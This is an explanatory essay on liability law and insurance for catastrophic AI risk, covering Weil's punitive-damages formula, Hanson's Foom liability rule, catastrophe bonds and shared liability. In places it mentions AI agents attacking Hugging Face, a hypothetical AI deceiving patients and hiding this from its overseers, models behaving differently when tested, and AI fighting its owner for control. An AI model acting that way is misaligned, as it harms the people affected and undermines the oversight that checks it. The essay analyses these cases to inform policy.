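The $500m disaster in the opening example would cost Anthropic less than 0.4% of these funds. Under strict liability, a developer this rich would choose the safer model A over model B even without insurance, as long as its managers took the risk seriously. For losses of this size, the lack of a large insurance policy matters much less than whether the law makes the developer pay for harm that testing missed.

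The small developer would still choose B. The $5m of cover that Armilla offers for any one model would barely change what the developer could pay, and Anthropic's success in raising money does not help the small developer's victims.

Anthropic also needs its money for computing. The Wall Street Journal counted about $450bn of cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which the company can't cancel. That is between $45bn and $64bn a year, so its cash and investments would cover two or three years of payments. thezvi gives a higher total for its computing commitments, roughly $800bn. The agreements with SpaceX's AI business alone will cost about $3.1bn a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

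In an ordinary year, Anthropic would expect its revenue to pay for much of this. After a disaster that frightened customers or led governments to halt its models, revenue could collapse while the bills were still due. The cloud companies and other creditors would then compete with victims for the remaining money. Anthropic could pay a judgment of $60bn or $70bn from the cash it held in June, but it might then fail within a few years.

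### What the owners could lose

The share of damages that victims can collect is a poor measure of what the owners stand to lose. Media reports before the listing valued Anthropic at between $1.5tn and $2tn, more than ten times its cash. Most of that value rests on expected profits. Victims could not easily collect it after a catastrophe, but the owners would lose it if the company failed.

Suppose the company could spend $500m a year to cut the annual probability of a $1tn disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The precaution would prevent $900m of expected harm a year, so society would want it. If the owners thought only about the $131.7bn, they would refuse, because the precaution would save them only about $119m a year. They would pay for it if they expected the disaster to destroy a company worth $1.5tn, since it would then save them $1.35bn a year.

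On this reasoning, a very valuable developer has a strong reason to avoid catastrophes even when it could pay for only a small part of one. Investors could also put a price on a disaster in advance by paying less for shares in more dangerous companies, but only if they can tell which companies are more dangerous. Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" in its prospectus but doesn't say how much it spends, according to the Hindustan Times article on its risk warnings. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July.

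The owners' stake can also discourage caution. If Anthropic's value depends on keeping up with competitors, a slow and careful release may seem to threaten the same $1.5tn. Trout lists this race for market share and overconfident founders among the distortions in frontier AI. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the listing, so an outside investor who judged the risk to be higher could sell shares but not outvote them.

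The case for compulsory insurance is weakened but not eliminated when a developer can pay for the harm it causes, because the developer may still underestimate the danger. OpenAI could have paid $100m in July, so a lack of assets can't explain the Hugging Face attack. An insurer with its own money at stake might have asked harder questions about the testing environment, but only if it had understood the risk and agreed to cover it.

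### Losses larger than insurers can carry

A loss can be too large to insure even when everyone knows its probability. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50bn of damage. The expected loss is $50m a year. But the insurer must keep $50bn available in case the disaster happens. If holding that capital costs 5% a year, that adds $2.5bn. The annual premium would have to be at least $2.55bn, or 51 times the expected loss.

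Insurers normally reduce this cost by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks. If the $50bn also covered nine other unrelated disasters, each as large and rare as this one, two of the ten would hardly ever happen in the same year. Each customer would then pay for only a tenth of the capital, and the developer's premium could fall to about $300m.

Most of even that premium would be a charge for capital, which a safer model would not reduce. Only $50m of the premium depends on safety. Halving the chance of disaster would save the developer $25m a year, which is the right amount, but insuring the safer model would still cost $275m a year. If cover is voluntary, the developer may decide that the price is too high and buy nothing.

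A shortage of insurance capital probably explains much of the gap in cover at the largest developers. The American nuclear pool insures only $500m per site, even though its engineers know far more about reactors than anyone knows about language models. Arrangements to cover losses too large for private insurers would address the shortage, but they would not show which model was safer.

### Losses that arrive together

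Correlated losses are a separate obstacle. About 700 agents that were supposed to work independently joined the July attack. An insurer that treated each agent as a separate risk would have expected a few to misbehave at any one time. Agents built on the same few models may respond similarly to the same situation, and the agents in the July attack could also communicate.

The same problem arises across different types of insurance. A fault in a widely used model could lead to liability claims against its developer, cyber claims from companies whose systems its agents entered, and claims from businesses that had to stop work. It could also reduce the value of AI companies' shares, some of which insurers hold as investments. The $50bn of capital in the example could not safely support all of these risks, because several could cause losses in the same week.

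Adding more insurers helps only if their losses are independent. Fifty insurers that each took $1bn of the developer's liability could share a $50bn loss, provided they had not all insured the developer's customers as well. If they had, dividing up the developer's policy would spread one large claim but leave them exposed to thousands of smaller ones. They would need to know which models their policyholders relied on, and insurers don't collect that information when they write policies with silent coverage.

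### When nobody knows the probability

Even a modest, isolated loss is hard to insure if nobody can estimate its probability. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers about hypothetical risks, some with well-specified probabilities and others with ambiguous ones. All three groups wanted higher premiums for the ambiguous risks. They were also concerned about insolvency and did not simply charge the expected loss plus a standard margin.

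Hypothetical questions are an imperfect guide to what an underwriter would charge a real client, but insurers have a sound reason to charge more when a probability is uncertain. Suppose an insurer sells $10m of cover to each of 1,000 companies and has $200m to pay claims. If each company has an independent 1% chance of a loss, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is well below 1%.

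Suppose half the experts put the probability at 0.1% and the other half at 1.9%. The average is still 1%, and the insurer still expects to pay $100m. But if the second group is right, the insurer should expect 19 claims a year. If each group is equally likely to be right, the chance of more than 20 claims rises to about 18%. The insurer needs more capital, although its expected loss has not changed. Selling more policies won't help, because a mistake about the probability affects all of them.

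When pricing a single one-year policy, an insurer that can afford the loss should consider only the average probability of that loss. The survey's results suggest that many professionals would ask for a higher premium anyway. A higher premium gives a customer with few assets another reason to go without cover.

Ambiguity can also remove the reward for safety. If an insurer can't tell whether a new model's yearly risk of disaster is 0.1% or 1.9%, it will charge at least as much as it would for model B, whose risk is known to be 1%. The new model may be as safe as A, but its developer won't get A's premium without a way to prove that. Kunreuther and his colleagues suggested better methods of assessing risk as one remedy.

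Experts disagree far more widely about AI than in this example. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was "close to zero", even though agents had attacked his company four months earlier. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An underwriter cannot get a usable number from either statement. Anthropic also concedes that models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

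The 2026 incidents provide some data, but not the probability of a catastrophe. More than 80 alleged losses of control could be a high or low rate, depending on how many times OpenAI ran its agents. Most of them were probably minor. An insurer can't infer how often an agent will shut down a hospital from how often one strays onto the internet, just as a count of small leaks at a reactor would not by itself give the probability of a meltdown.

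The insurance professionals in the survey at least knew what they were being asked to price, but Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers did worst with dangers they had never considered. These two kinds of ignorance lead to opposite errors. An underwriter who recognises an uncertain danger tends to charge more or refuse cover, while one who has overlooked it charges nothing for a danger the policy may cover.

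Before July, an insurer writing a cyber policy for a company like Hugging Face would have thought about criminals, hostile states and careless staff, but had much less reason to think about another company's test. Insurers can now add that danger to their questionnaires and exclusions. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models sometimes acquire unexpected abilities in training that may go unnoticed until after release, so insurers can't ask about them in advance.

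## Punitive damages for near misses: Gabriel Weil's proposal

Even the richest developer could not pay for every disaster it might cause, and after the worst of them there might be no court left to sue in. The law could still make developers pay for such risks by collecting the money earlier, when the same model causes a smaller harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). (Tort law is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.) His scheme combines strict liability, punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, and compulsory insurance.

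### Harms after which nobody can collect

Weil calls a harm practically non-compensable if its victims could never collect the damages a court would award them. Human extinction is the extreme case. Other examples are a disaster that stopped the courts from working and one that cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay.

Weil's paper set the limit of insurability at $1tn. In a later interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he put the largest available insurance policies at about $10bn, far more than the $300m that OpenAI reportedly bought. He would now start with a low limit and let developers raise it. If a developer showed that it could insure itself for $100bn, courts would handle harms up to that amount in the ordinary way and treat anything larger as uninsurable.

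American law also undervalues the loss of life. In almost every state, a dead person's estate can sue for losses the person suffered before dying, and close relatives can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who lost it. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, the damages under these rules would be zero. Weil doesn't expect a court to reach that conclusion, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

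### Strict liability for dangerous models

American courts already impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts to treat training and deploying AI systems the same way when the systems have unpredictable abilities and goals that their developers can't control.

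Under negligence, a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, there may be no such precaution. Claims over a product's design have the same problem, because the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts also ask fairly narrow questions about care. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a smaller car would have been enough. A court would be just as unlikely to ask whether a developer should have released its model at all, so negligence does little to stop activities that do more harm than good.

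Weil thinks courts could extend strict liability to AI without much change to existing doctrine, but he doubts they will until they take the danger more seriously.

Other legal scholars dispute whether they should. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that the usual case for strict liability ignores its effect on insurance. Strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, he argues, if it makes insuring against injuries much more expensive. His view may carry some weight with judges, because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and courts often consult the institute's summaries of the law.

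In response to the worry that strict liability would slow innovation, Weil argues that it discourages a project only if the risks exceed the benefits. It also gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a negligence standard requires only established ones. But if courts and insurers overestimate the risks, strict liability will also stop some projects that would have done more good than harm.

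### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to make a developer pay for a risk it took, whether or not it was reckless.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. The drug makes them ill, and they sue. The damage is limited, but the developer could not have been sure beforehand that a system willing to do this would not cause greater harm.

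Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, assigns numbers to the case. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe. The expected harm of that catastrophe is $2bn, so each participant receives $20m in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The $2bn is the right total only if a near miss like this was certain to reach court. If the chance was one in ten, the developer's expected payment was $200m for a $2bn risk. To charge for the whole risk, the court would have to award $20bn.

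Suppose a deployment has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10m harm that victims can sue over, and a one in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $10tn catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10m. Victims will sue over the smaller harm in only one in 1,000 such deployments, so a court must award $10bn in punitive damages in that case for the developer to expect to pay $10m per deployment for the risk of catastrophe.

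A tenfold error in the estimated chance of catastrophe changes the award tenfold.

| Estimated chance of the $10tn catastrophe | Expected cost of the catastrophe | Punitive damages if the $10m harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $1m | $1bn |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10m | $10bn |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100m | $100bn |

An error in the estimated chance of the smaller harm has the opposite effect. If the true chance were one in 100, the award should be $1bn. A jury that overestimated the chance of the catastrophe tenfold and underestimated the chance of the smaller harm tenfold would award 100 times too much.

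Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

*N* is the expected cost of the uninsurable harm the developer risked. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe, and equals 1 in the simplest case. In the example, *N* is $10m, *CP* is $10m, and *CT* is one-thousandth of $10m, or $10,000, so the formula gives $10bn.

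Weil defines *CT* as expected harm, but later writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system "has actually done". This inconsistency hardly matters for a widely used model that causes many small harms, because the actual total will be close to the expected one. But if *CT* for a single rare near miss is the $10m of harm actually done, the award falls from $10bn to $10m, and the developer expects to pay $10,000 for a risk that costs other people $10m. A statute based on the formula would have to specify expected harm.

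### Who could pay $10bn?

The proposal is meant to deal with judgment-proof developers, but a developer may be unable to pay the punitive damages too. In the example, the compensation and punitive damages come to $10.01bn, slightly more than the largest policy Weil thinks is available. Anthropic could have paid this from its cash in June 2026. The opening example's developer, with $100m, could not, so it would expect to lose only $100,000 over the near miss, a hundredth of what the scheme is meant to charge.

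The amounts are far larger for extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly $10m, or $80 quadrillion for eight billion people, so a one in a million chance of losing everyone has an expected cost of $80bn. If a near miss were certain, the award would be $80bn, which a developer with Anthropic's $131.7bn could pay. If the near miss had a one in ten chance, the award would have to be $800bn, and with a one in 1,000 chance it would have to be $80tn. The scheme can charge in full for a risk of this size only if near misses are much more likely than not, though a partial charge would still be better than none.

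### Insurance that grows with a model's abilities

Weil would therefore require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more capable of doing harm. He suggests combining this with a licence. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could cause and set the amount of cover. The developer could then deploy the model if an insurer agreed to sell it a policy, or if investors agreed to put up enough capital to replace one.

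This would bring the charge forward to the day of deployment. Like Trout, Weil expects an insurer to charge for the danger even if the developer doesn't believe in it.

In the example, an insurer would have to charge $10,010,000 to break even, of which $10m would cover the punitive damages and $10,000 the ordinary compensation. Halving the chance of catastrophe would save the developer $5m if the insurer could verify the reduction. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* points out that insurers don't yet have the methods to underwrite such a policy.

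Some states, including California and New York, could remove nearly all of this premium because they don't let insurers pay punitive damages. They ban it because insurance would let wrongdoers pass on their punishment. Under such a ban, the insurer would charge $10,000, and the price would no longer reflect the risk of catastrophe. A developer with $100m would again have little to lose. A legislature that required the insurance could reasonably exempt Weil's damages from the ban, because they don't depend on bad conduct and work more like a delayed fee than a punishment.

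Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model, even though it also makes insurance compulsory, because operators pay nothing for losses above its cap. He thinks this may be acceptable for reactors, since regulators know how to make them safe. Nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the tail risk themselves. Trout defends caps by arguing that no firm can lose more than it has anyway. Punitive damages for near misses partly address this argument, because they make a developer pay for the risk of losses it couldn't cover while it still has money.

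### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil suggests that experts could estimate *N* by testing the model after the near miss. For each route to a catastrophe, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the model was capable of taking it, and another to estimate the chance that a capable model would do so. They would multiply the two chances by the size of the loss, then add up the results for all the routes. The total would be a minimum for *N*, because the experts may have missed some routes. The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have at deployment, with the information the developer had or should have had.

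Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' estimates of the risk to be improvised, to vary widely and to miss much of the available evidence. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of the risk, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the model failed. He also argues that juries can err in individual cases as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect.

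That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the right award is $10bn, but half of all juries overestimate the catastrophe tenfold and the other half underestimate it tenfold. They award $100bn and $1bn, which average $50.5bn, about five times too much. But a developer that can pay at most $10bn would pay either $10bn or $1bn, an average of $5.5bn, about half of what it should pay. Errors that look balanced can therefore make the charge much too high for a rich developer and too low for a poorer one.

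Trout also suspects that developers would find good lawyers a better investment than safety. This is plausible because a developer pays for safety work before every deployment, but pays for a trial only after a near miss. If a $100m legal team could halve the $10bn award, the developer would expect to spend $100,000 on lawyers and save $5m. Safety work that halved the chance of catastrophe would also save $5m, but would almost certainly cost more than $100,000.

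The reasonable person's estimate creates another problem when a dangerous disposition is well hidden. If nobody could have distinguished a safer model from a more dangerous one at deployment, *N* and the expected punitive damages are the same for both, so the developer has no reason to choose the safer one. But it does have a reason to look for evidence that its model is safe, because good evidence would lower *N*.

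### Awards a thousand times the harm

American courts would have to change two established rules before they could award $10bn for a $10m injury. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which is even harder to prove than negligence. The US Constitution also limits their size. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $2m in a case with $4,000 of actual harm, a ratio of 500 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and wrote that few awards with a ratio of ten or more would be constitutional.

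The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in the example is 1,000 to 1. At nine to one, the punitive damages would be $90m, and the developer would expect to pay $90,000. That is less than 1% of the right charge, which is the catastrophe's expected cost of $10m.

Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios. The best known is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring other people. Nearly all the victims of Weil's catastrophe would be people other than the plaintiff. A patient in the clinical trial could also have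 died in the catastrophe, but one patient's share of a $10tn loss is very small.

Weil argues that the constitutional limits exist partly so that companies know what penalties they face, and that a statute announcing the new damages in advance would give them that notice. This argument answers the objection about ratios well, but the rule about other victims less well. He doesn't expect courts to act without legislation. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, another economist, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts did not adopt that simpler idea, even though it came from scholars Weil describes as more prestigious than himself.

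### When a developer suppresses the warnings

A developer could reduce its payments by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train its model never to lie to patients, but the model would still deceive its overseers when more was at stake. Weil acknowledges this problem, and his formula addresses it in two ways.

One is the division by *CT*. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of the $10m harm from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. The formula raises the award from $10bn to $100bn, so the developer still expects to pay $10m in punitive damages. Suppressing the warnings saves it only ordinary compensation. But if the developer can't pay more than $10bn, its expected punitive damages fall to $1m, a saving of $9m. The division works even less well if the jury doesn't know that the warnings have become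 rarer.

Weil also argues that the award should depend on how closely the two harms respond to the same precautions, which he measures with an elasticity. If precautions that halve the expected small harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. In the formula, *EP* is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and *EA* is the average for all compensable harms.

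Suppose the $10m harm could happen in two equally likely ways. The system might deceive patients, with an elasticity of 0.9, or miscalculate a dose, with an elasticity of 0.1. The average elasticity is 0.5, so the award would be $18bn for deception and $2bn for the miscalculation. The difference makes sense because we learn much more about how a system might cause a catastrophe when it deceives people than when it gets a sum wrong.

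The elasticities divide the charge between cases but don't change its total. With values of 0.009 and 0.001, the awards would still be $18bn and $2bn, even though neither harm would be closely connected with the catastrophe. If a court instead multiplied the basic $10bn award by *EP* alone, the awards would shrink to $90m and $10m. That seems fairer to the developer, but it would leave almost all of the catastrophic risk uncharged. Changing the formula can't make a near miss informative if it has little connection with the catastrophe.

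A developer could also keep a near miss out of court by settling. Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. If 99% of a $10bn award went to the fund, the patients would receive $110m, including their compensation. The developer could offer them $200m to drop the case, and both sides would be better off at the fund's expense. To prevent this, the law would have to give the fund or the state a say in any settlement.

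### Catastrophes without warning

The scheme puts no price on the risk of a catastrophe unless similar but smaller failures occur. If a model behaved perfectly until it could succeed in causing a catastrophe, courts would have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. Trout doubts that suitable near misses will be easy to find, and Weil calls their possible absence an important limit of his proposal.

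Weil doesn't think this is the most likely case. A misaligned system might have narrow aims, plan only a short way ahead, or try to take control and fail. He imagines one that defrauds people online to gather resources before its operators shut it down. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might count as a near miss too, though a jury would have to decide how much worse it could have been. Weil also notes that the proposal could work even if no court ever awarded punitive damages, provided developers expected that a dangerous model would probably cause a near miss before a catastrophe.

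It is very uncertain whether developers should expect that. The expectation matters most for the most capable systems, which may also be the best at hiding. If developers and insurers believed that near misses were rare, they could reasonably accept a higher risk of catastrophe, and Weil agrees that other policies would then have to address that risk.

Lawsuits also cannot address some harms. Weil sees no plausible claim against a company that publishes a model's weights and thereby pushes a competitor to release a dangerous system too early. He expects difficulties with foreign developers unless countries agree to enforce one another's judgments. He also expects difficulties with governments that take over AI companies, because a government can often refuse to be sued.

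### Robin Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and cost little if it wasn't. He reasoned that each such disaster probably has many near misses, so larger penalties for closer misses should also discourage the disaster.

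Like Weil, he would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance. His formula for the damages is:

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, while *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose. *N*, which has a different meaning here from Weil's, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
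- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $10m and *F* at 5, and the clinical trial system met three conditions: it was an agent, it lied, and its owner monitored it badly. The damages would be $20m × 5³, or $2.5bn. If the jury rejected the claim of poor monitoring, the damages would fall to $500m. If all eight conditions applied, the damages would be about $7.8tn.

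Under the rule, jurors don't have to estimate the probability of extinction, and developers can work out in advance roughly what each kind of failure would cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote that he could see the rule helping if it were enforced worldwide. A response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, recommends it as a modest improvement on a pause in research, with compulsory insurance of $10bn to $100bn for the most ambitious laboratories.

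Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives equal weight to all eight conditions, and several are matters of degree, so juries would still have to decide whether a system that sometimes helped write its own code was "self-improving". The formula also ignores how often near misses happen. If a developer made them ten times rarer without reducing the chance of catastrophe, its expected damages under this formula would fall by 90%, whereas Weil's formula would leave its expected punitive damages unchanged if the developer could pay them.

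Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested as a compromise that experts spend a year designing a formula that approximated Weil's but used quantities a jury could easily measure. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could write such a formula into law, but he didn't think anyone yet knew enough to design it.

### Bills for and against

Weil concedes that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that "tort reform" nearly always means making it harder. He hopes AI will be an exception, because making developers pay for harm is milder than a ban or a pause. In February 2026 he was still presenting his three-part framework as a proposal, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026).

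Legislators have so far been more interested in his first step than in the other two. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using their models. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. Both bills focus on harm that has happened, so neither would do much about a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay.

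Other bills would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their models if the developers published certain technical information.

California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. The March 2025 version gave developers immunity from civil claims if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill would have given a certified developer only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

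The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. It sets up a system for designating expert AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Its one clause on lawsuits over harm from AI makes the fact that a system was audited under a standard identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also doesn't create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard.

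SB 813 therefore affects the evidence in a tort case but doesn't create or block a claim. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the clause's exact meaning unclear, but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. BSA (2026), a software industry group that opposed the bill, complained that it didn't explain how a standard becomes "identified". The group also feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits for their own defence. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish fault, but the signed text doesn't include this.

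An audit could help a developer in a negligence case by showing that the developer took care, or hurt it by recording a danger that the developer then ignored. Under strict liability, care would no longer matter, but an audit might still be the best evidence of the risk a reasonable developer should have seen, which is the estimate juries would need most under Weil's proposal. California won't have designated auditors for some time. Newsom has ordered the state to publish its criteria for them by 1 May 2027.

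## Catastrophe bonds, shared liability and government cover

Audits may help an insurer judge a developer's risk, but the insurer still needs enough money to pay for a disaster. Four proposals would each raise that money from a different source: investors, the developer's competitors, an insurer that developers own together, and the government. The table gives government cover two rows because it works very differently depending on whether the government charges for it.

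| Proposal | Who pays for the disaster | What the developer pays beforehand | Does a riskier developer pay more beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, up to the amount they put in | Interest every year | Yes, if investors or assessors can see the difference |
| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its competitors | Nothing | No |
| Compulsory cover from a mutual | The mutual, using its members' money | A premium every year | Yes, if the mutual prices each member separately |
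| Free government backstop | Private insurers, then taxpayers | Nothing for the government's share | Not for that share |
| Government cover for a fee | Taxpayers | A fee for each training run | Only if the fee depends on more than the model's size |

### One year of a catastrophe bond

Insurers already pass some of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil propose an AI version in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). The AI developer sets up a separate company to hold the investors' money (the principal) in safe assets, and pays the investors interest (the coupon) each year. If an event defined in the contract (the trigger) occurs, some or all of the principal goes towards claims and the investors lose that money. Otherwise they get the principal back when the bond ends.

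Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want another four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk. A one-year bond would have that expected loss if, for example, there were a 2% chance of a trigger that took the whole principal. The coupon would then be between 10% (2% + 4 × 2%) and 14% (2% + 6 × 2%). They think a large developer might pay about $10m a year, which would support a $100m bond at a 10% coupon.

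| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon the developer pays | $10m | $10m |
| Principal that goes back to investors | $100m | 0 |
| Principal that goes towards claims | 0 | $100m |
| Investors' gain or loss | +$10m | −$90m |

On average the investors gain $8m, and they would normally also keep the interest that the safe assets earn. The developer pays the same $10m in either case, and after a disaster the bond covers $100m of claims against it. A fixed coupon would therefore give the developer less reason to take care, so Reti and Weil would add a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices.

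### What the coupon would reveal

If *p* is the expected yearly loss and *m* is the multiple of it that investors want on top, the coupon is *p* × (1 + *m*). Anyone who knows both the coupon and the multiple can work out what investors think the risk is. But nobody observes the multiple directly, and on older catastrophe bonds it has ranged from about two to five. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% a year if the multiple is two, and 1.7% if it is six.

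Comparing two developers' coupons is more informative, because investors' general nervousness affects both. In the opening example, models A and B have 0.1% and 1% chances of a $500m disaster. If the multiple is five, a $500m bond would cost the developer $3m a year with A and $30m with B. That $27m gap far exceeds the extra $2m that B earns. It is also six times the true difference in expected harm, so the developer would reject B even if it earned $20m more than A, in which case society would be better off with B.

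All this requires investors to tell A from B. Buyers of hurricane bonds can study more than a century of storms, which don't behave differently when someone is measuring them, while buyers of AI bonds would depend on what developers disclosed and what auditors found. Reti and Weil count this as an advantage, because developers would have to publish risk figures and accept audits before anyone would invest. But then most of the information would come from the audits. Trout and colleagues similarly object that somebody still has to assess the risk before issuing the bond, so bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits.

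The coupon would also reflect more than safety. A disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably push down AI companies' shares, so investors would lose on the bond just as their other holdings fell. They would want a higher coupon to compensate, or would have to protect themselves by betting against technology shares. If the bonds didn't sell at all, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that the risk is higher than developers have assumed, but it might equally mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

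Five developers paying $10m each would support $350m to $500m of cover, which Reti and Weil think could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years. Anthropic held more than 25 times the larger figure in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. The main benefit of a bond for the richest developers would therefore be an outside assessment of their risk by investors with money at stake.

### Choosing the trigger

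The AI Frontiers article describes three kinds of trigger. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, when a measurable event occurs (such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources), or when industry-wide losses from AI pass a certain level.

These triggers would have produced different results after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A bond that paid whenever a developer's agents broke into another company's computers would have paid within days, though the attack was far from a catastrophe. A bond that required a court ruling would still not have paid by December. A trigger based on industry losses would almost certainly not have been reached. It would also spread the cost of one developer's failure over all developers, a weakness Reti and Weil acknowledge.

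One proposal is to combine two triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. Someone must still report the event, and California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents. A developer with a bond would want to report an event that made money available for claims against it, but would worry that the report might raise the coupon on its next bond.

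### Making competitors pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the remainder. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which solvent insurers cover the claims against one that has failed.

Suppose five developers can each pay $100bn, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $300bn disaster. If one of them does, it pays $100bn and fails, and the other four owe $50bn each. Each developer therefore expects to pay $100m a year for its own disasters and $200m for the others', but none pays anything until a disaster happens.

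Friedman would give riskier developers a larger share of the bill, using a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue from AI. This incentive is weaker than it looks because the formula affects only a developer's share of the bill for *other* companies' disasters, not its liability for its own. If one of the four survivors had twice the weight of each of the others, it would owe $80bn instead of $50bn, and its expected yearly bill would rise by $120m. But computing power and revenue measure a developer's size, so a developer choosing between models A and B of the same size would have the same weight with either.

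Friedman takes the idea of a formula from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. The agency collects its charges in advance and keeps them in a fund. Shared liability would come closer to a present price on risk if developers also paid in advance, especially since a disaster might cut every AI company's revenue just as the $50bn bills arrived.

### Would competitors watch one another?

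Friedman expects most of the benefit to come from developers monitoring one another. If one of the five halved its own risk, it would save $50m a year and the other four would save $25m each, or $100m in total. Without shared liability, victims would bear that $100m, and they have no way to inspect a developer beforehand. Competitors have the expertise to do so, and shared liability would give them a reason to use it.

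Developers who share liability would also be tempted to free-ride. An inspection programme that cost $40m a year and halved one developer's risk would be worth $100m to its four competitors together, but none would fund it alone to save $25m. Four companies can probably agree to pay $10m each more easily than dozens of reactor owners could agree to split a similar bill. The nuclear record is still not very encouraging, because reactor owners also shared liability and set up a joint inspectorate only after Three Mile Island.

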